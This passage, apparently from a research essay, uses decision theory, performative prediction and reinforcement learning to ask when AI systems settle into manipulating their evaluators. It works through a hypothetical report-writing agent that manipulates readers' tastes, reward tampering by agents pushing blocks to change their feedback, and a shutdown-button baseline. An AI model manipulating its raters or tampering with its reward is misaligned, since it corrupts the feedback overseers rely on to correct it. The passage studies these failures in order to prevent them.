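Much of the argument about deliberation concerns counterexamples to causal decision theory that the philosopher Andy Egan published in 2007. The best known involves a button that kills all psychopaths. *No Regrets* (Arntzenius, 2007) gives a version with numbers. Johnny would like to live in a world without psychopaths, but doesn't want to die. Pressing is worth 10 to him if he is not a psychopath and −100 if he is, and not pressing is worth 0. He thinks there is only a 1% chance that he is a psychopath, but he would put the chance at 90% if he pressed and at 0% if he didn't.

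Pressing the button can't turn Johnny into a psychopath, so causal decision theory uses his current 1% credence that he is one. Pressing then has an expected value of 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9, so the theory recommends it. Egan thinks this is plainly irrational, because someone about to press should confidently expect it to cause the worse outcome. Evidential decision theory supports Egan's verdict, because it uses the 90% probability that Johnny is a psychopath given that he presses, which puts the value of pressing at −89. *Egan and Agents* treats this as a dilemma, because evidential decision theory has its own trouble with Newcomb's problem.

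Armendt replies that Egan takes causal decision theory's advice for one set of beliefs and applies it to another. Once Johnny is sure he will press, the theory also values pressing at −89 and tells him not to. Armendt suspects that the intuition against pressing comes from revising Johnny's beliefs once and stopping there. If Johnny revised them again and became sure that he would not press, he would be confident that he isn't a psychopath, and pressing would look good again.

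If Johnny keeps deliberating, he reaches an equilibrium at which pressing is worth 0. This requires a 1/11 chance that he is a psychopath, so he must be about 10% likely to press. Arntzenius puts this figure at 10/110, which would be exact if only psychopaths pressed. He holds that a rational person ends deliberation with these probabilities, and that decision theory is a standard for the probabilities rather than for the act that follows.

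Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, objects that in many such cases this proposal depends on an incorrect way of calculating expected utilities. Plommer tentatively prefers James Joyce's proposal. As Armendt explains it, Joyce thinks people must use any free information that matters to their choice. Deliberation keeps producing such information until it reaches equilibrium, where the options are tied and the person should just pick one.

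Gallow, reviewing *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, doubts that simply picking between tied options is harmless. Suppose you must drink from one of two vials, and a predictor who is right 60% of the time has poisoned the one she expected you to choose. For a tiny fee, you can let a coin decide, which gives you a 50% chance of surviving. On Joyce's account, you deliberate until each vial looks 50% likely to be poisoned, decline to pay, and pick one. But you then have a 60% chance of picking the poisoned vial. If you had to decide first whether to use the coin and only later which vial to drink, you should pay, according to Joyce's theory. Gallow sees no reason why the two cases should differ. As in the mixed equilibrium of the shutdown game, the value you compute for the tied options differs from the value you get by picking one.

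Others question the intuition itself. Solomon suggests in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* that risk aversion may partly explain it. Johnny could gain 10 or lose 100 by pressing, so a cautious person might refuse even if the chance of being a psychopath were fairly low.

These replies are less helpful for a given-state agent. Johnny's problem is self-frustrating, so his starting point matters only if he stops deliberating early. Gathering more information, as Joyce demands, moves him back towards the middle, but it would move a report-writing agent that starts at 70% all the way to manipulation. Egan's complaint is also harder to answer here. A causal decision theorist can say that nothing Johnny does will change whether he is a psychopath, but the report-writing agent can change its reader's taste, and it can work out that honesty would actually earn 8 and manipulation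 7.

### Rules for choosing among equilibria

A theory could avoid relying on the starting point by adding a rule for choosing among equilibria. Requiring the choice to be ratifiable isn't enough. Schwarz says this requirement was a popular addition to causal decision theory in the early 1980s. Joyce distinguishes a strong version, which forbids any act you know you will regret choosing, from a weak one, which forbids such an act only if you have an alternative you wouldn't regret. The strong version forbids both of Johnny's options, and the weak one forbids neither. Both versions allow the report-writing agent to choose either report, because it would regret neither.

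Arntzenius notes that if deliberation really were a process, it could leave someone in an equilibrium with lower utility than another, which seems unfortunate for an ideally rational person. He therefore treats the process as an aid to understanding and adds the condition that an ideally rational person is always in an equilibrium with at least as much utility as any other. Under this condition, the report-writing agent is honest, because honesty is worth 8 instead of 7.

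Game theorists have a similar choice of rules. In *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten distinguished payoff dominance from risk dominance. One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if every player gets more in it. Risk dominance favours the equilibrium that is safer when players are unsure what the others will do. In the game between two copies of a given-state agent, it selects the action that is best when the other copy is equally likely to choose either action. Harsanyi and Selten put payoff dominance first, but Harsanyi later came to prefer risk dominance.

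When each of the two options reliably produces its own state, these rules fall into two groups. Payoff dominance and Arntzenius's rule both compare u(H,n) with u(M,m). Risk dominance compares the leads L_H and L_M, and so does the proposal by Gallow and David Barnett to choose the option with the higher degree of ratifiability. Following the dynamics from an even start gives the same answer as risk dominance, because the threshold is below 50% exactly when L_M is larger than L_H.

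The two groups can disagree in either direction. Here an unmanipulated reader always gives honesty 8 and M 2, while the manipulated reader's scores vary:

| Manipulated reader's scores for H and M | Threshold | Larger lead, or even start | Higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 7 | 60% | Honesty | Honesty |
| 3 and 10 | 46% | Manipulation | Manipulation |
| 6 and 10 | 60% | Honesty | Manipulation |
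| 0 and 7 | 46% | Manipulation | Honesty |

Choosing the higher value undoes much of what the designers wanted, even though it looks like the more rational rule. When both options are ratifiable, the agent compares 8 for honesty with the score a manipulated reader would give M, as an ordinary maximiser does. In the third row, it therefore manipulates a reader to gain 2 points. Comparing the leads keeps the agent honest there, but in the fourth row it makes the agent manipulate a reader for a lower score than honesty would have earned.

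Philosophers disagree about whether the agent needs a rule beyond using its current beliefs, and about what such a rule should do. Armendt thinks no further rule is needed. Gallow wants a theory whose advice doesn't depend on the agent's prediction of its own choice, while Arntzenius wants one that specifies what the agent should predict.

### Choosing a belief directly

Demski takes Arntzenius's kind of rule further in *FixDT*, a post about "fixed-point decision theory", a name that Demski credits to Scott Garrabrant. It begins with magic that works only for people who believe in it, such as the wall in the Harry Potter books that leads to a hidden railway platform. An agent with an ordinary prior is stuck, because it either happens to start with the right belief or it doesn't. Demski instead starts the agent with a function f that describes what would happen if it held each possible belief.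 The agent then follows two constraints:

- The belief p it settles on must not refute itself, so f(p) = p.
- Among the beliefs that pass this test, it must choose one with the highest expected utility.

For the report-writing agent, f gives the chance that the agent manipulates, given its self-prediction. The consistent predictions are the agent's three equilibria, at 0%, 60% and 100%, which produce average scores of 8, 7.4 and 7. FixDT chooses 0%, so the agent is honest. Like Arntzenius's rule, FixDT would choose manipulation if a manipulated reader gave M a score of 10.

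Demski doubts that an agent could learn f. Suppose the report-writing agent has settled on manipulation, and one of its hypotheses is that it will manipulate no matter what it predicts. That hypothesis is false, but it matches the agent's actual behaviour as long as the agent keeps predicting manipulation. The agent therefore never sees evidence against it, and never discovers that a prediction of honesty would also have come true.

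Agents may more easily learn consistent beliefs that are attractive, meaning that nearby beliefs lead to outcomes even closer to them. Demski warns that these can be terrible. In one example, a news network forecasts bank runs, and its forecasts help cause them. Each week there are about 5% more runs than it predicted, so its honest forecasts keep rising and the runs rise with them. The network could lower its forecasts by 10%, but viewers might notice and add the 10% back.

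A commenter doesn't see why limiting the agent to attractive beliefs is so bad, and sketches an agent that learns which of two systems it controls while obeying that limit. For the report-writing agent, the limit would rule out only the 60% prediction, which is worse than honesty anyway. Manipulation with certainty would remain, because it is as attractive to an agent that starts close enough to it as honesty with certainty is to one that starts near honesty.

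## Do trained systems settle into these equilibria?

A trained system can settle into one of these equilibria without predicting its own behaviour. Many reinforcement learning algorithms, which learn from rewards by trial and error, keep a running estimate of the reward each action brings. Each estimate averages the rewards the system received when it tried that action, and the evaluator's state at those times may have depended on how the system was behaving.

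Suppose the report-writing system sends its reader a report every day, and the reader's taste depends on the mix of reports over the past few weeks, so today's report makes almost no difference. If 90% of recent reports were M, the manipulative kind, there is a 90% chance that the reader has the manipulated taste. An honest report then earns 3.5 on average and M earns 6.5, so the system learns to prefer M. If only 10% of recent reports were M, an honest report earns 7.5 and M earns 2.5, so the system learns to be honest. A given-state agent would compute the same values if it predicted a 90% or 10% chance that it would send M. The trained system doesn't need to predict its own behaviour, because its recent reports have already put the reader in the corresponding state.

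The result is different if each report changes its reader just before the reader scores it. Whatever the system did before, honest reports then average 8 and M averages 7, so a system that tries both learns to be honest. A simple learner that values each report by its own score accounts for a report's influence on the reader within a single trial, but misses influence that builds up over many trials. As with the reader who partly forecasts the report, the trap can appear once the system's habits set the reader's taste in 20% of cases.

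### Environments that respond to a policy

Bell and colleagues study learners like this in what they call Newcomblike decision processes, where rewards can depend on the agent's policy (the probability it gives each action in each situation) as well as on the action it takes. Their main example is a self-driving car. If the car chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving, and other drivers can't tell which it chose, careful driving will probably look better. But once people know that these cars are always careful, they may cut in front of them, which makes careful driving slower and means it prevents fewer accidents. Recommenders can have the same problem, because some viewers skip a cat video they would enjoy to keep their recommendations from filling up with cats.

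The main theorem applies when the learner becomes greedy, meaning that its probability of choosing an action with the highest estimated value approaches 1, and when its estimates become accurate if its policy converges. Any policy the learner converges to must then be ratifiable, which means that every action it still uses is a best action given that policy. If the policy kept using a worse action, the learner would eventually estimate that action's value accurately and stop choosing it. Standard algorithms such as Q-learning meet the accuracy condition if they never stop exploring, use suitable learning rates, and face rewards that change continuously with the policy.

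By the theorem, the report-writing system can converge only to its three equilibria, at 0%, 60% and 100% manipulation. Bell and colleagues give a similar example, a coordination game against an opponent who follows the agent's policy. Both players get 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and 0 if they choose differently. If the policy chooses a with probability p, the expected reward is 2p for a and 1 − p for b. The ratifiable policies are always choosing a, always choosing b, and choosing a one-third of the time, with average rewards of 2, 1 and 2/3. A learner that has settled on b gets half of what it could have, but whenever it tries a, it gets 0 because its opponent still chooses b.

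Sometimes the theorem implies that the learner cannot converge to the best policy. In the paper's version of Newcomb's problem, always taking one box earns 10 and always taking both earns 5. But under any fixed policy, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one, so the learner can only converge to always taking both.

A learner that stops exploring can settle on a bad policy in more ways. Its estimates only have to be accurate for the actions it keeps taking, so any policy that always takes the same action can be a resting point. A slightly better alternative, such as option X (the manipulative report without the persuasion), can stop M from being ratifiable, but it offers no protection if the system never tries it.

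### When learning doesn't settle

A ratifiable policy always exists when rewards change continuously with the policy, but a learner may not reach one. An epsilon-greedy learner chooses the action with the highest estimated value most of the time and explores at random otherwise. It always favours one action, so it can't converge in Death in Damascus, where the only ratifiable policy chooses each city half the time.

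A softmax learner can mix its actions more evenly. It gives higher probabilities to actions with higher estimates, and a setting called the temperature determines how strongly it favours them. Bell and colleagues tested such learners on a version of Death in Damascus where someone who meets Death in Aleppo gets 5 instead of 0. The only ratifiable policy, which is also the best, is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time. They lowered the temperature at many different speeds, running at least 20,000 simulations at each, and the learners converged reliably if it fell slowly enough.

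Even slow cooling doesn't guarantee convergence. The researchers constructed a problem with three actions whose only ratifiable policy is an even mixture, and proved that a softmax learner almost surely never converges to any policy. They also simulated rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who copies the learner's probabilities, with 1 point for a win and −10 for a loss. Epsilon-greedy learners kept switching between the three moves in longer and longer cycles. The researchers suspect that slowly cooling softmax learners don't converge in this game either, but they haven't proved it.

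These problems are self-frustrating, whereas the report-writing trap is self-reinforcing. By another of their theorems, if a nearly greedy learner's long-run action frequencies settle, any actions that keep a positive share must be equally good when the learner uses each one exclusively. Constant honesty earns 8 and constant manipulation earns 7, so if the frequencies settle, one of the two must take over, but the theorem doesn't determine which.

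For a softmax learner, we can work out how cooling affects the answer. M's lead over honesty is 10p − 6, so at temperature τ the learner's policy is consistent with its estimates when

p = 1 / (1 + exp((6 − 10p)/τ))

At temperature τ = 3 there is only one solution, in which the learner writes M about 22% of the time. At τ = 1 there are three, at about 0.3%, 67% and 98%. A learner that starts at a high temperature begins near 50%, and if the temperature falls slowly enough, it follows the single solution down towards honesty. A learner that starts at a low temperature and already writes M most of the time stays near 98%.

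Slow cooling therefore leads to the same option as deliberation that starts from even odds, and that isn't always the option with the higher score. Language models don't start reward training near even odds, though, because they already have habits from earlier training.

### Retraining and performative stability

Machine learning researchers study a similar loop under the name "performative prediction", where deploying a model changes the data it will face. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) traces related ideas back to work on economic forecasting in 1928. The modern framework comes from Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, who distinguish two goals. Write θ for a model, D(θ) for the distribution of data after its deployment, and ℓ for the loss, a measure of error. Then

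Performatively stable: θ_S minimises the average of ℓ(Z; θ) over θ, with Z drawn from D(θ_S)

Performatively optimal: θ_O minimises the average of ℓ(Z; θ) over θ, with Z drawn from D(θ)

The first definition uses the data that θ_S produces to compare all models, whereas the second uses the data that each model would itself produce. A stable model is therefore like a given-state agent whose choice is ratifiable, and an optimal model is like an ordinary maximiser.

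Developers often deal with changing data by retraining. They deploy a model, collect new data, fit the best model to those data, deploy it, and repeat. If this process settles, it settles on a stable model. According to the later overview *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023), retraining converges to a unique stable model if

ε < γ/β

Here ε measures how much the data change when the model changes, γ how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and β how quickly the slope of the loss can change. When the data change little enough in response to the model, there is only one stable model, so the starting point doesn't matter. Perdomo and colleagues also give conditions under which stable and optimal models are close.

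The report-writing system doesn't meet such a condition, because its best report switches from H to M as soon as the share of readers with taste m passes 60%, so a tiny change in the data can change the model completely. The softmax version responds more smoothly. Its probability of writing M changes by at most 10/(4τ) per unit change in p, so it can have only one equilibrium when the temperature τ is above 2.5. The drawback of smoothing is that the learner still manipulates 22% of the time at τ = 3.

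### Learners that count the response

Performative reinforcement learning extends this framework to systems that choose actions. Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, describe earlier methods as repeated retraining, where each new policy is optimal for the environment that the previous policy created. These methods are designed to find stable policies, which earlier work had shown can fall short of the optimum by a fixed amount, however long training lasts.

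Chen and Huang's algorithm makes small changes to a policy, measures how the policy's value changes once the environment has responded, and uses the results to estimate how to improve it. They prove that the algorithm approaches an optimal policy in polynomial time if a bonus for randomness is large enough relative to how strongly the environment responds to the policy.

Designers worried about manipulation may prefer a stable policy to an optimal one, although stable policies are considered a second-best substitute in this literature. If a manipulated reader gives M a 10, the optimal policy manipulates, while a stable policy could be honest. An algorithm that finds the optimum removes the trap by restoring the incentive to manipulate, which the designers wanted to eliminate.

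A lending simulation shows how much a learner can lose by ignoring how people respond to its policy. In *Simulating Eutopia*, Palit, Das and colleagues (2026) simulated 12,000 men and 12,000 women based on US income data. Approved borrowers who repay become wealthier, and groups that receive more loans apply more often. The researchers compared a standard learner with one that accounts for those responses. They trained each for 1,000 episodes, deployed it for 3,000 more, and averaged the results over ten runs.

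| Lender's objective | Learner | Total profit (millions) | Final wealth gap between men and women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | Standard | 1.09 | 3,138 |
| Profit only | Counts the response | 7.50 | 1,181 |
| Profit, with a penalty for the wealth gap | Standard | 0.37 | 745 |
| Profit, with a penalty for the wealth gap | Counts the response | 4.91 | 47 |

With most objectives, the standard learner ended up approving almost everyone. But the borrowers in this simulation don't evaluate the lender, whose profit follows a fixed formula. The experiment shows what a learner can gain by anticipating people's responses, but it doesn't involve manipulating an evaluator or show that the standard learner had reached a stable policy.

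An agent can also escape the worse equilibrium by scoring whole policies instead of single actions. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built an agent that does this for a list of candidate policies. In Newcomb's problem with prizes of $10 and $1, it takes one box whenever the predictor is more than 55% accurate, which is the best policy. They report that the approach is also optimal in the coordination game. But they gave the agent the full table of rewards and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. A system that scored whole policies by the ratings they produce would also manipulate its raters whenever that raised its ratings.

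### Decoupled approval

Decoupled approval is the closest method to the given-state rule that researchers have tested in training. It draws one action to carry out and another to ask the supervisor about. Uesato and colleagues ran it in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The simulator stores the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, so the agent can change its feedback by pushing them.

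| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard reinforcement learning, with feedback the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The last row suggests that agents disturb the blocks about 6% of the time without gaining from it. (A policy gradient method directly adjusts the probabilities of actions, making those with better feedback more likely.) The results are encouraging, especially because Uesato and colleagues think this environment doesn't fully satisfy the assumption behind their guarantee, that tampering adds the same amount to the feedback on every action. But moving a block is a separate act from collecting apples, so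 the experiment tests whether the method removes an ordinary incentive to tamper. Pushing the blocks has little of the structure that makes manipulation self-fulfilling.

In the report-writing example, we can calculate what the policy gradient version would do. Suppose the report that the system sends determines the reader's taste, and the reader then scores a separately drawn report. The average push towards M is proportional to

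p(1 − p) · (10p − 6)

This is negative below p = 0.6 and positive above it, so training drives the system to honesty or to manipulation depending on where it starts. If the reader scored the report the system actually sent, the push would be proportional to p(1 − p) · (7 − 8), which is always towards honesty. Decoupling therefore creates the trap here but, like the given-state rule, it would help if a manipulated reader gave M a 10.

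The published guarantee is that each update will, on average, equal the update from uncorrupted feedback. It doesn't cover this case, because a manipulated reader changes the ranking of the reports.

Uesato and colleagues found another kind of dependence on the starting point, even when their assumption holds. In a tiny problem with two actions, the good action deserves a score of 1 and the bad one deserves 0, but carrying out the bad action adds 10 to whatever score the system receives on that step. The system draws its action and its query separately, so under any fixed policy the good action should look better by 1. They ran Q-learning 100 times with each of three methods, using random starting estimates:

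- Ordinary approval favoured the good action in none of the runs.
- Decoupled approval without a correction for how often the system queries each action favoured it in 15% of runs.
- Decoupled approval with that correction favoured it in 98% of runs.

The uncorrected version fails because the policy changes during training. While the system prefers the bad action, it usually carries out that action and also asks about it, so most of the scores recorded for the bad action are inflated by 10. When it switches to the good action, it mostly asks about that one and gets scores near 1. Averaged over both periods, the bad action looks better. The correction gives more weight to queries that the current policy rarely makes, which removes the link between the action the system carries out and the one it asks about.

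This resembles self-fulfilling manipulation, because a system that starts out unlikely to tamper can stay that way, and one that starts out tampering tends to continue. But the causes differ. The uncorrected learner mistakes a correlation in its own history for an effect of the query, whereas the learner in the report-writing example can prefer to manipulate even when its averages for its current policy are perfectly accurate.

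### A fresh model in every round

Developers can also train in rounds. People rate one model's outputs, the developers train a new model from scratch on those ratings, and the cycle repeats. No model benefits from changing its raters, because their later ratings apply to its successor's outputs. This removes the ordinary incentive to manipulate, provided the training doesn't reward a model for its successors' scores.

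The self-fulfilling equilibria can still survive, however. Suppose people's tastes follow the reports they read in the last round, and each new model learns to write whichever report those people rate higher. If the first model writes M less than 60% of the time, every later model is honest. If it writes M more often than that, every later model manipulates. This happens even though no model is trained to influence anyone, because each one learns from people whose tastes were shaped by its predecessor's reports.

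This procedure is repeated retraining with the raters as the data, so it can settle only at performatively stable points. Developers could escape the bad stable point only if they had some raters whom earlier models hadn't influenced. M is stable only if at least 60% of the ratings come from people with taste m.

Training in rounds can also cycle. Take the example where persuasive reports make readers wary. If the first model is honest, its readers are unsuspecting and prefer persuasion, so the second model is persuasive. Its readers become wary and prefer honesty, so the third model is honest again. There is a mixed equilibrium at 33% persuasion, but models that always write the top-rated report miss it because they switch between 0% and 100%.

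*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* also includes stability results for retrained language models. Even without raters, repeatedly training a model on generated text can damage it by making parts of the original distribution disappear.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

Some researchers have proposed building AI systems that only make predictions, partly because such systems wouldn't pursue goals in the world. Developers could train them with a proper scoring rule, which gives a forecaster the highest expected score for reporting its real beliefs. That guarantee normally assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the event. According to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025), McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956. Chan (2022) showed in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* that when a forecast does affect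 the event, a proper scoring rule can reward experts for using their predictions to manipulate the world.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the AI reports a probability r, the actual probability of a run becomes

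f(r) = r − 1.5(r − 0.1)(r − 0.6)(r − 0.9)

A report is self-fulfilling when f(r) = r, which happens at 10%, 60% and 90%. Each of these forecasts is accurate if the newspaper publishes it, but the bank is much safer with the 10% forecast.

Under the quadratic score, a common proper scoring rule, a forecaster that counts every effect of its report would announce that a run is certain. For a report r, the score is twice the probability assigned to the outcome that occurred, minus r² + (1 − r)². Accurate reports of 10% and 90% both have an expected score of 0.82. A report of 100% makes the probability of a run 94.6%, so its expected score is 2 × 0.946 − 1 = 0.892, the highest available. That report is inaccurate and would probably ruin the bank.

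Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the report with the highest score is almost never accurate unless it rules out some outcome. In their simulations of 948 random problems with five possible outcomes, the average distance between the best-scoring report and the true probabilities was 0.10, even though the forecast affected the outcome in only a simple, linear way. When an event has two outcomes, a designer can make the error as small as desired by choosing the right scoring rule, as long as there is a limit on how strongly the forecast affects the event. No scoring rule can do this for three or more outcomes.

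As an alternative, Oesterheld and colleagues discuss holding the outcome probabilities fixed while the forecaster chooses its report, then updating those probabilities and repeating. This is the given-state rule applied to forecasting. The process can settle only on accurate forecasts, but which one it reaches depends on the initial report. From 50%, the reports fall to 47.6%, then 44.6%, and eventually 10%. From 70%, they rise to 71.8% and eventually 90%. Oesterheld and colleagues think such a system could be safer because it is honest and doesn't choose between self-fulfilling forecasts to serve a goal. They also suggest using it only where there is a single, desirable self-fulfilling forecast, which would exclude the bank example.

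Which of these forecasts a trained predictor makes depends on what training rewards. The blog post *Predictors as Agents* argued that a powerful predictor would steer people towards whichever self-fulfilling forecast was easiest to get right. In its example, Bob asks an AI whether his colleague Alice will denounce him, and either answer could lead them to make it true. Its author later withdrew the argument. If a model predicts outcome A 70% of the time and B 30%, and its predictions come true, its new training data contain A and B in the same proportions. Training on these data improves its model of each outcome but doesn't push it to predict B more often, even if B is easier to predict. The model stays near its starting mix, perhaps drifting towards A.

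That correction applies to training that only fits a model to data. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) lists ways in which a predictor could still come to steer outcomes, such as searching for the forecast with the highest expected score or competing in a market that rewards accuracy. In one example, a hospital gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. Some patients have a 90% risk without this care and a 20% risk with it. If the model predicts 90%, they get the care and their risk falls to 20%. Retraining then lowers the prediction to 20%, so they lose the care and their risk returns to 90%, and the prediction keeps moving back and forth across the threshold. A predictor that maximised its accuracy score would report exactly 70%, and the patient would get no extra care.

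Hudson's remedy is to ask at least two predictors what would happen under each possible action and score each predictor relative to the others. A predictor then gains nothing by steering the hospital towards a more predictable action, because the other predictors' scores rise too. Hudson proves that, if the predictors know the true probabilities, the hospital can use their forecasts to find the action it prefers. In simulations with eight actions and eight outcomes, training predictors this way produced more accurate predictions and better decisions than unmodified training. It also removed manipulative behaviour that a model had already learned.

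### What the experiments isolate

Most of this evidence concerns the ordinary incentive to manipulate. Uesato and colleagues' standard agents moved the blocks because doing so raised their recorded reward. Hudson deliberately let training reward the predictors for their effect on the decision. The flattery experiments by Cheng, Lee and colleagues also concern only this incentive.

None of these experiments isolates self-fulfilling manipulation. The 100-run test of decoupled approval comes closest, because the same learning rule led to opposite results from different starting estimates, but its bad outcome came from misleading averages that a correction could fix. The coordination game has the right structure, but Bell and colleagues ran their softmax simulations on other problems. The case that trained systems could end up manipulating in this way therefore rests mainly on theorems about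 where learners can settle, plus calculations from invented examples.

A direct test with a language model would need two copies that differ only in how often they flatter people at the start, for example 30% and 80% of the time. Raters would read a batch of each copy's recent answers and then score separately drawn answers, as in decoupled approval. If the copies moved apart, one towards candour and one towards flattery, that would be evidence of two self-reinforcing equilibria. The experimenters would also need to repeat the training with new raters who hadn't read the earlier answers. If the copies still moved apart, the training method would probably be the cause, not the raters. If both copies became flatterers in every condition, the simplest explanation would be that people prefer flattery anyway.

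## Does fixing the evaluator's state in advance remove the bad equilibrium?

Manipulation becomes self-fulfilling when an agent ignores its influence on the evaluator and also infers the evaluator's state from its own expected behaviour. A designer can keep the first feature and drop the second by choosing the imputed state before the agent starts to deliberate. In the report-writing example, write q₀ for a constant chance that the reader has the manipulated taste, m. The honest report (H) and the manipulative one (M) are then worth

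V(H) = 8 − 5q₀

V(M) = 2 + 5q₀

Neither formula contains the agent's self-prediction, so the agent ranks the reports the same way whatever it expects to do. This leaves only one equilibrium, unless q₀ is exactly 60%, in which case the two reports tie.

Fixing the evaluator's state in advance leaves one equilibrium, but it may still be the bad one. If q₀ is 70%, H is worth 4.5 and M is worth 5.5, so the agent writes M every time, even if it began by expecting to be honest. The baseline must therefore describe an evaluator that prefers honest work.

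With a baseline of q₀ = 0, the agent compares 8 for H with 2 for M in both versions of the example, and chooses H. The scores a manipulated evaluator would give don't enter the calculation, so the designer no longer needs to know whether that evaluator would give M a 7 or a 10.

A baseline that looks neutral can be unsafe. Suppose the designer assumes the system picks at random. In the report-writing example, this gives q₀ = 50%, and the agent is honest. In the recommender example, it gives the user a 50% chance of a partisan taste. That is well above the 25% at which the inflammatory feed becomes the agent's better choice, so the agent chooses that feed. The random baseline also depends on how the options are listed, as an agent's first guess about its own behaviour can.

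Even an accurate picture of an undisturbed reader isn't always safe. In the example where persuasion makes readers wary, an unsuspecting reader scores a persuasive report 8 and an honest one 6. An agent that always assumes an unsuspecting reader therefore persuades every time, and its readers become wary and score it 3. The agent that relied on its self-prediction persuaded only a third of its readers, so in this example the self-prediction loop limited the manipulation.

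### Three ways to choose the baseline

The most general treatment of fixed baselines is the path-specific objective that Farquhar and colleagues propose. They split the state of the world into a delicate part, which the agent should not use as a means to an end, and a robust part, which it may influence freely. The agent then compares each action with a default action, ā. The robust part responds to the action under consideration, while the delicate part takes the values it would have had under ā. When the evaluator's state is the only delicate part and the agent acts once, this becomes

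V(a) = Σₑ P(e | do(ā)) · u(a, e)

The distribution over e depends on ā, but not on a or on what the agent expects to do. In the modified diagram, no path runs from the action through the delicate state to the score, so the agent has no control incentive over that state.

A state can be delicate for reasons other than the difficulty of describing what we want. Farquhar and colleagues mention the market price of an asset, which the law might forbid an agent from deliberately moving. They also mention the program that computes the reward, which is delicate because a penalty for editing it is useless if the edit removes the penalty.

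They suggest three ways to estimate the delicate state:

| Method | Imputed state | What the designer needs | Possible value of q₀ in the report-writing example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | What would happen under a trusted hypothetical policy | A good simulation of the whole system | 0, if the trusted policy always writes H |
| State baseline | What a rule about the state's usual changes predicts | Knowledge of how the state changes by itself | 5%, if one reader in twenty comes to prefer M anyway |
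| Fixed state | A recorded state, such as the initial one | A record, and little change since | 0 or 1, depending on the reader's recorded taste |

Farquhar and colleagues consider the policy baseline the most principled of the three and the other two to be heuristics. They class decoupled approval as a policy baseline that uses the agent's own current policy instead of a trusted one, which is why the self-fulfilling loop can persist under that method.

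A recorded state may be a bad one to preserve. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot and at first endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. If the developers train the chatbot to satisfy Charlie's initial preferences, it may encourage those patterns, even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system records his preferences, the best policy by those preferences is likewise to keep showing him conspiracy posts.

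Freezing a person's preferences can also leave a reason to influence that person. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he isn't pursuing it. An AI assistant could motivate him to become one, though he would then dislike the life. An assistant that changes his motivation does well by his initial preferences. The assistant scores the outcome by those frozen preferences, but Derek's later motivation still affects which outcome occurs. To remove this incentive, the designer would have to treat his motivation as delicate too.

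### What happens to the ice cream

Farquhar and colleagues first tested their method on the ice-cream example, in which a person blocks the short way. They compared returns under an ordinary reward and a corrected one. The ordinary reward gives 10 points for the short way and 1 for the long way. The corrected reward subtracts 11 points for knocking the person into the river.

| Agent | Behaviour | Ordinary return | Return with the barging penalty |
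|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Barges, then takes the short way | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | Takes the long way | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with random slips | Usually takes the long way, but sometimes barges by accident | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The path-specific agent gets the highest possible return under the corrected reward, even though it never observed the penalty. Its low return under the ordinary reward is intended, because that reward leaves out the harm to the person.

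The agent in the last row has a 10% chance of acting at random at each step. If it happens to push the person in, it sees that the path is clear and takes the short way. Farquhar and colleagues regard this as an advantage, since the harm has already happened and the agent might as well adapt. But these accidents raise the agent's ordinary return from 1 to 1.43, so a developer who trained many such agents and kept those with the highest ordinary returns would be selecting for agents that have more of them. To avoid this, the developer has to use the path-specific score both to select agents and to determine each agent's actions.

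The experiment doesn't test the trap, because barging is a separate act, and even a self-predicting agent wouldn't settle on it if pushing took any effort.

### When the baseline is false

Armstrong's *A brief note on factoring out certain variables*, a reply to Taylor and Olah, proposed a fixed baseline of this kind. Armstrong conceded that the separate distribution over actions might not have a natural definition and that the method might behave oddly.

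Taylor replied that a distribution chosen in advance doesn't reflect what the AI will really do, so the AI can end up with false beliefs. Suppose the variable is whether someone presses a shutdown button, and its distribution is chosen by assuming that the AI acts at random. Nobody would shut down such an AI. The real AI is then sure that nobody will press the button, even if its actual plans are alarming, so it makes no effort to check whether anyone has.

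How serious this is depends on the problem. In the report-writing example, a baseline of honest writing leads the agent to write honestly, so its belief that the reader is unmanipulated is true. But in the shutdown game, every fixed belief except a 50% chance of a press leads to behaviour that makes that belief wrong.

False beliefs also matter when other people influence the evaluator. If a rival's reports have already given most readers the taste m, an agent that imputes n will keep writing honest reports and getting 3 for them. A designer might accept that loss, but the false belief is harder to accept if the agent also uses it for other decisions, such as whether to warn the readers that someone is manipulating them.

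Armstrong suggested updating the baseline on what the AI has already done, which raises questions about agents that act repeatedly. Another suggestion in the comments was to use a baseline that predicts the AI well, given that the AI relies on it. But this brings back the loop. An agent that imputes q₀ = 0 writes H and one that imputes q₀ = 1 writes M, so both baselines predict the agent perfectly. Designers can choose the safe one, but they need a criterion besides accuracy to identify it.

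### Lotteries and hidden mechanisms

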